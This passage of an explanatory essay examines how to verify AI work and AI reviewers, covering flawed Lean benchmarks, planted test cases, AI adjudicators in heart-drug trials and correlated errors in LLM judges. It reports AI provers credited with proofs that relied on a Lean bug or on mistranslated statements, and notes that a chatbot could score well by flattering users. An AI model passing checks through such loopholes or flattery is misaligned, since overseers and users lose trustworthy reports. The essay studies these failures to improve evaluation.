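Proof checkers leave less room for error. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI writes a mathematical statement and its proof, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. A persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result. But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one somebody meant to prove.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited about 10,000 Lean problems from five collections and altered copies of them. Their software raised 4,833 warnings, including false alarms and repeats. For 398 of the warnings, it proved mechanically that something was wrong.

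One faulty problem was meant to describe the smallest period of a repeating pattern. Its formal version required that no smaller number be a period, but under the definition used, zero always counts as a period. No pattern could meet that condition, so a model could prove any claim about a pattern assumed to meet it. Lean also evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, which can change a problem without any visible error.

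Other faults make a true claim impossible to prove. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identifies 16 such problems in one popular collection, some caused only by missing brackets. The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean could make it report success for a proof that the kernel had not properly checked, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs credited to the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

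The risk grows when the AI translates the problem into a formal statement as well as proving it. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), a self-published evaluation, tested an AI prover on 823 textbook problems. The prover produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problems in the book. At least 249 of the verified proofs were therefore for statements that did not match the original problem.

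*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes good ways to catch such mistakes in a collection of 7,559 formal statements built by Google DeepMind and others. The maintainers have fixed 291 mistranslations. Contributors add easy facts that should follow from each new definition, since a definition that makes a known fact false must be wrong. The maintainers also have AI systems try to prove and disprove the statements. When an attempt succeeds, it is usually because of a mistranslation.

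Agreeing on the statement before anyone has a proof also helps, much as a trial's charter fixes its definitions before the first case arrives. In 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under certain outside forces. Its formal proof used the statement already in this collection, with only technical changes, so OpenAI couldn't have worded the statement to suit its proof. People still had to judge whether the statement was faithful, but reading a statement is far less work than checking a long proof.

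### Planting cases with known answers

Developers can also test the reviewers by mixing outputs already known to be right or wrong into the normal queue. For example, they can take a correct medical answer and multiply the dose by ten. The unaltered answer should go to other reviewers, so that nobody can score well by rejecting everything. If reviewers miss 10 of 100 planted errors, their true miss rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 5% and 18%.

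A project's past acceptance of a change is an imperfect standard for checking reviewers' verdicts. METR mixed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted into the set that maintainers reviewed. The maintainers, who didn't know which changes came from people, accepted only 68% of these. Some of the rejected changes may have been poor ones that earlier maintainers let through, or standards may have risen since. The maintainers also lacked some of the automatic checks they would normally have had.

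METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% became 50%. That is right only if maintainers never accept a bad change. In a small separate check, METR had them review changes that had failed the tests, and they accepted one for only one of 27 reported faults, or about 4%. If 4% is their false-positive rate, the trial formula gives:

share of good changes = (0.34 − 0.04) / (0.68 − 0.04) = 0.47

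The correction is small here, but a developer that planted only good cases wouldn't know that.

Planted cases can also test the grading rules. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each task's author writes a deliberately wrong solution and tries to get it past the grading. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the official one, to check that it passes. A second valid solution would probably have exposed the flaw in the "get_annotation" test, because the person writing it would have had no reason to pick that name. Cognition reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, though it is assessing its own product.

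The main weakness of planted cases is that they contain only mistakes somebody thought of. The probe's failure in the Wen experiment suggests that errors that remain after training for approval may be harder to notice than a tenfold dose. A developer should add real mistakes to the planted set as they are found.

### Waiting to see what happens

Later events can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant in a test of reviewers. A code change may cause a crash three months after a reviewer approved it, or a patient may get worse after following advice that a physician marked as safe.

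Some later outcomes are also human verdicts. For example, a project's maintainers decide whether to accept a change, and METR's planted cases suggest that they might decide differently another time. Returning chatbot users are easy to count, but a chatbot could do well on that measure by flattering them.

Other events are objective but hard to interpret. If 80 of 100 people with back pain recover after taking a chatbot's advice, the advice may have done nothing, because 80 might have recovered anyway. Good advice can also precede a bad outcome. To learn whether the advice helped, researchers usually have to compare people who took it with people who didn't, and even that rarely shows whether a reviewer was right about a particular answer.

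The heart-failure trials recorded deaths whatever the committee had decided, so the researchers could follow the rejected cases too. AI developers have more difficulty following up on rejected outputs. If a reviewer blocks a chatbot's answer, no user acts on it, and the developer learns only about mistakes among the approved answers. For software, the developer can run a random sample of rejected changes in an isolated copy of the system, but it can't release chemistry answers that were rejected as dangerous to find out which rejections were unnecessary.

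### Questions with no outside check

| Question | Outside check | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does this program sort a list correctly? | Run it on many lists | Seconds |
| Does this reply miss a known drug interaction? | Look it up | Minutes |
| Will this code change cause faults in use? | Watch for faults | Months |
| Does this chatbot make lonely users more isolated? | Compare randomly chosen groups of users | A year or more |
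| Is this joke too cruel? | None | None |

A developer could in principle test for harms that appear late by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot and following them for a year, as in a drug trial. If one version doubled the rate of a rare harm from 1 user in 10,000 to 2, the developer would need about 235,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest companies have enough users, but they would also need consent and a reliable way to learn what happened to people outside the app. The developer might well have replaced both versions by the time the results arrived. The results would also describe each version as a whole, so the developer couldn't tell which of a user's thousand conversations had caused the harm or which reviewer should have stopped it.

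Later outcomes don't settle value judgements. Chandra and colleagues found that AI agents were excellent at calculations but seemed to lack physicists' "taste" in choosing problems, and often proposed ones that people might find dull. The researchers describe this as an impression they can't quantify. Counting how many physicists later work on a proposed problem would only measure the taste of more physicists.

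Many judgements mix a prediction with a preference. In one FrontierCode task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a multi-line warning that produces the right output today, but the solution fails because a future change to the logging function could send part of the warning to the wrong place. The project's history might eventually show how often such changes happen, but the maintainer still has to decide how much untidiness to accept to guard against them.

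When part of a verdict is purely a preference, a developer can check that part only by testing whether the reviewers' preferences match those of the people they are supposed to represent. If the reviewers call 30% of jokes too cruel, the developer can ask a large random sample of users to judge the same jokes. A much higher or lower percentage among users would show that the reviewers are unrepresentative, but not that the users are right about cruelty.

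## Using human verdicts to judge an AI judge

Surveying users about every joke would be slow and expensive, so a developer might use an AI judge instead. Developers usually test such a judge by how often it agrees with people, so a correct verdict lowers its score when the people are wrong.

### The best score a perfect judge could get

In TECOS, two expert committees agreed on 82.7% of possible hospitalisations for heart failure. Suppose that each committee was right with the same probability, a, and that their errors were independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

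a² + (1 − a)² = 0.827

(2a − 1)² = 2 × 0.827 − 1 = 0.654

a = 0.904

Each committee would then be right about 90.4% of the time, so a perfect AI judge would agree with either one on only about 90% of cases. An AI judge as accurate as the committees, with independent errors, would agree with either one on 82.7%.

Even 90% is too generous if the committees share mistakes, because a shared mistake counts as agreement. When two committees disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. The 17.3% of cases in dispute therefore account for errors on about 8.7% of cases by each committee, if they err equally often. The agreement rate can't reveal how many further mistakes they made together. Independent errors would coincide on about 0.9% of cases. If the committees were in fact both wrong on 5%, each would be right only 86% of the time, and three imaginary AI judges would score as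 follows:

| AI judge | Really right | Matches first committee | Matches second committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Makes only the mistakes that both committees make | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| Copies the first committee exactly | 86% | 100% | 83% |

Scoring the judges against the first committee reverses their correct ranking. The second committee's verdicts would expose the copy, but not the judge that makes only the shared mistakes, because that judge outscores the perfect one against both committees.

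An AI trained on a committee's verdicts can pick up that committee's habits. For example, it might learn to always count a patient who arrives with both pneumonia and fluid on the lungs. *Applications of AI in Event Adjudication* (Badrouchi, 2025) describes systems trained on thousands of committee verdicts. On DELIVER, a heart failure trial, the AI agreed with the committee 83% of the time overall and 96% of the time when it was confident.

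The 83% is about what one might expect from a second committee. The 96% is above the 90% ceiling, but that doesn't prove the AI is imitating the first committee, because the ceiling is an average over easy and hard cases, and two committees would probably also agree more often on the cases where the AI is confident. A better test would score the AI against a second committee whose verdicts weren't used to train it.

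### AI adjudicators in drug trials

Other researchers have tested AI adjudicators on data from completed trials, again using human verdicts as the truth. Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials*, built a system called Auto-MACE. It prompts OpenAI's o1-mini model to classify events, and a second model trained on adjudicated events rates the confidence of each verdict. They tested it on PARADISE-MI, which compared two heart drugs in 5,661 patients after a heart attack.

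In *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication* (2026), Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues developed an algorithm called ADAPT-CEC on one trial and adapted it to another, EUCLID, using just 20 suspected events of each type. They also tried a hybrid version, in which people judged the 30% of suspected events on which the algorithm was least certain, and GPT-4 on its own. In *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (2025), Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly used GPT-4 to classify deaths as cardiovascular or not.

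| AI adjudicator | Who supplied the truth | Match with the truth | Hazard ratio (AI, human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-MACE | PARADISE-MI's physician committee | 86% of deaths, 76% of possible heart attacks, 84% of possible strokes | 0.91, 0.90 |
| ADAPT-CEC alone | EUCLID's human adjudicators | 86.4% of events, 99.4% of non-events | 0.98, 1.02 |
| ADAPT-CEC with people | EUCLID's human adjudicators | 95.6% of events, 99.6% of non-events | 1.04, 1.02 |
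| GPT-4 alone | EUCLID's human adjudicators | 76.3% of events, 99.8% of non-events | 1.06, 1.02 |
| GPT-4 at Eli Lilly | Human experts | 68% of deaths | Not applicable |

Auto-MACE was confident about only 46% of the possible heart attacks. It matched the committee on 89% of those but only about 65% of the rest. Two committees might also disagree often about the rest, so without a second committee's verdicts we can't tell whether Auto-MACE did worse than physicians would have.

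The hybrid's figures overstate the AI's accuracy, because people decided 30% of the suspected events. ADAPT-CEC alone missed 13.6% of the events that people had counted, and the hybrid missed 4.4%. About a third of the events ADAPT-CEC missed were therefore among the cases it was more certain about, and sending only uncertain cases to people wouldn't catch them.

The figures for non-events may also be less impressive than they look. Vemulapalli and colleagues give the number of suspected events as 13,885, which is also the number of patients who joined EUCLID. If the count includes patients who had no suspected event, most of the non-events were trivially easy to classify.

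The 68% score at Eli Lilly looks poor compared with MOST, where two committee members agreed on the broad category of 84% of deaths, although MOST involved different patients and an extra category for unknown causes. The score also depends on the mix of cases. If 68% of the deaths were cardiovascular, a program that always answered "cardiovascular" would have scored the same.

Part of the problem may have arisen earlier, when an AI searched the records for relevant medical events and found only 71% of them. Sivarajkumar and colleagues had another language model grade the reasoning behind the verdicts for 100 patients. The reasoning averaged 0.98 out of 1 for logical consistency but 0.31 for getting the timeline right. A model's grades need checking too, but these fit the familiar danger that an explanation can be logically consistent and still get the dates wrong.

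An AI can outscore human adjudicators only if the correct answers come from a source other than those adjudicators. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports that a specialised model outscored human adjudicators on 1,046 accounts of phone calls with patients in a Chinese trial. The model looked for deaths, hospital stays and use of medication, which researchers can often confirm from records. If a panel of senior physicians had supplied the answers instead, a higher score would show that the model agreed with the panel more often than the adjudicators did.

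### Why a matching trial result proves little about single verdicts

The hazard ratios in the table are all close to the human ones, which the researchers present as a success. This is good evidence against a large error that favours one of the treatments, and avoiding such an error may matter most in a trial.

A hazard ratio close to the one from human verdicts is weak evidence that an AI judge's individual verdicts are right. In the EUCLID trial, GPT-4 missed nearly a quarter of the events, yet its verdicts gave a hazard ratio of 1.06, compared with 1.02 from the human verdicts. The two drugs worked about equally well, so deciding each suspected event by coin toss would also usually give a ratio near 1.

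An effective drug wouldn't make this a much better test of missed events. Suppose that, in two groups of equal size, 400 patients on a new drug and 500 on an old one have a heart attack. An AI that misses a quarter of the heart attacks in each group counts 300 and 375, so the ratio is still 0.80. False positives would pull the ratio towards 1, but the AI adjudicators in EUCLID made few.

Human committees don't always match each other this closely. Scirica and colleagues report that the hazard ratio for heart-failure hospitalisation in TECOS was 1.00 with the first committee's verdicts and 0.94 with the second's. That difference is larger than those between Auto-MACE and its committee and between the EUCLID hybrid and the human adjudicators, though all of them are well within the margin of error.

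### AI judges of AI text

Researchers who use AI judges to grade chatbots often accept a judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This standard is more sensible than requiring a fixed score because it accounts for how hard the question is. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) makes the standard a formal rule and calls a judge "human-like" if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average.

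Several 2026 studies make the same kind of comparison. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues), a judge classified what chatbots did with a claim after a user challenged it. *EUDAIMONIA* tested a judge on whether responses broke a stated rule, and *Beyond Social Pressure* tested one on whether a model gave way under pressure. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compared judges with five experts.

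| Source | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alnasser and colleagues, what happened to the claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Beyond Social Pressure* | 0.41–0.47 | 0.40 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| *Judge's Verdict*, judges that passed | 0.78–0.82 | 0.80 |

These figures can mislead by making the judges look nearly interchangeable with people, as the first row shows. Alnasser and colleagues had one expert label 320 responses by whether they maintained, softened, abandoned or replaced the claim, and a second expert label 100 of them. The two experts agreed on 69 of the 100 responses, and the judge matched them on only 31 of those 69 (44.9%).

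This is hard to reconcile with the judge's 70.9% agreement with the first expert across all 320 responses. Even if the judge had sided with the first expert in all 31 disputes, it would have matched that expert on only 62% of the 100 responses, compared with at least 75% of the other 220. The 100 therefore seem to have been much harder for the judge. The two kappas in the table aren't a fair comparison because they come from different sets of responses.

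Alnasser and colleagues attribute the low match to the fine distinctions between categories. When they merged "maintained" with "softened" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the judge matched the experts on 85.2% of the responses where the experts agreed. On other aspects, such as whether the chatbot deferred to an outside authority, it matched them on 84–96%. So the judge seems usable for judging whether a chatbot kept its claim, but not how much the chatbot softened it.

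Low agreement between people also makes the test easier to pass. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no case, any third verdict must match one of them. An AI judge that decides by coin toss will therefore match each person on about half of the disputed cases, so on those cases it will appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, show the effect on real data. In one dataset, five people had labelled whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The people's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.70, and an AI judge's agreement with their majority was 0.72. Splitting the cases by how much people had disagreed gave a different picture:

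| Cases | Share | Agreement between people | Agreement of judge with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge scored above the human figure only where people disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels make the judge falsely appear to match the human majority. That seems right, but the first row exaggerates the judge's weakness. The people score 1.00 there only because the researchers selected cases on which those people agreed. A sixth person, like the judge, would probably have disagreed with some of their verdicts.

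An AI judge's measured agreement with people also depends on whether researchers compare it with one person or with several people's combined verdict. Suppose people are right 90% of the time and err independently. Two of them would agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases, but one of them would match the majority of five others on 89%. An AI judge only as accurate as a person would therefore seem to beat people if it were scored against the majority while they were scored against each other. The study of scientific laws compares its judges with the combined label of five experts, so a kappa at the bottom of the human range may mean that the judge was slightly worse than a typical expert.

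Small samples are another weakness. *Beyond Social Pressure* measured agreement between people on only 30 items. A kappa calculated from 30 yes-or-no verdicts has a margin of error of at least 0.3 in either direction, so a judge could be much better or worse than people without the comparison showing it.

### When the judge and the model make the same mistake

Another problem, which drug-trial committees don't have, is that an AI judge may resemble the AI it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from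 different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers as the key for marking others. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the judge would get 80 right, a weak model gets 60 right, and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer to 9 of those 15, the judge marks all 9 as correct. It also marks the weak model wrong on the 5 questions that only the judge gets wrong. The weak model therefore scores 60 + 9 − 5 = 64.

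A stronger model gets 90 right. It gains 5 marks for mistakes it shares with the judge but loses 12 for right answers that the judge gets wrong, so it scores 83. Its measured lead over the weaker model is 19 points, when its real lead is 30. The researchers found that judges in their data overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

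Using a judge from another company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six strong ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, but the majority vote of all eleven was still slightly less accurate than that of the first three judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

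A judge with a different design can also share these mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers without writing any text. They took 84 cases in which Jev was confident but disagreed with the human label, and compared its answers with those of three ordinary language models. Of the 252 verdicts from these models, 242 (96%) matched Jev's, about twice as many as independent errors would produce.

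Some of these may be mistakes in the human labels. On the datasets with several raters per case, the raters had disagreed about 62 of the 72 cases in question. But Jev and the three language models also seem to share a tendency to give fewer high scores than people do. Each put at most about 4% of its scores for learners' essays in the top two levels, while human raters put 36% there.

This matters for schemes like the EUCLID hybrid that check only uncertain verdicts. If the first judge is confidently wrong, nobody reviews the case, and even if a second AI did, it would often make the same mistake.

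### A fairer test

A developer should start by having at least three people judge each case separately, without seeing the AI's verdict or explanation, since people who see AI suggestions tend to defer to them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a way to use these verdicts. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara have all judged the same 100 outputs. The developer sets Ana's verdicts aside and checks whether the AI or Ana matches Ben and Cara better, then does the same for Ben and for Cara. The AI passes if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it beats at least half of the people by more than chance would explain.

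This method compares the AI and each person with the same target, which avoids the unfair comparison with a majority, but it needs the same people to judge every case. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human verdicts per case, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, the AI passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% significance level, an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. The panel's alpha may therefore fall by only 0.01 if the human alpha is 0.90, but by 0.07 if it is 0.30.

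Omar and colleagues tested 18 AI judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings (35.3%), or 95 (47.3%) when each used its best prompt. Results depended heavily on the question. Every judge passed for one set of restaurant reviews, but on a dataset about loneliness, where people's alpha was 0.90, no judge kept the panel's alpha above 0.61.

One dataset of pictures also had reference labels, so the researchers could check whether the right judges passed the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. That is encouraging, though whether a photograph shows a cat is a much more settled question than whether a reply is kind.

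About 100 cases are often enough for the test, but Omar and colleagues recommend it only where the reviewers' alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1. A judge can also pass by following the larger of two groups of reviewers and ignoring the smaller, so a developer who cares about both groups should test the judge against each one separately. No test based only on human verdicts can detect a bias that the reviewers and the judge share.

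The developer can learn more by reopening cases. Suppose that an AI judge and the majority of the reviewers disagree on 150 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. New reviewers with more time and better evidence judge these 150 again, mixed with 150 of the 850 cases on which the two sides agreed. They don't know who gave which verdict, or which cases were in dispute. Say they side with the AI in 90 of the disputes and with the first reviewers in 60, and reject the shared verdict in 6 of the 150 agreed cases. Scaling those 6 up to all 850 gives 34 shared mistakes:

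| | Cases | AI judge wrong | First reviewers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides disagreed | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| The two sides agreed | 850 | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 1,000 | 94 | 124 |

The AI matched the reviewers only 85% of the time, but it was right on about 91% of cases, compared with about 88% for the reviewers. If the developer had reopened only the disputes, it would have missed the 34 shared mistakes and put the AI's accuracy at 94%. The figure of 34 is rough, since 6 out of 150 is compatible with about 13 to 72 shared mistakes among the 850.

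The new reviewers can also be wrong, so the developer should recheck any answer key that the judge contradicts and use outside evidence wherever it exists, such as the later deaths in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*.

Kim and colleagues also recommend measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it grades, because a judge may be more likely to accept mistakes it would have made itself.
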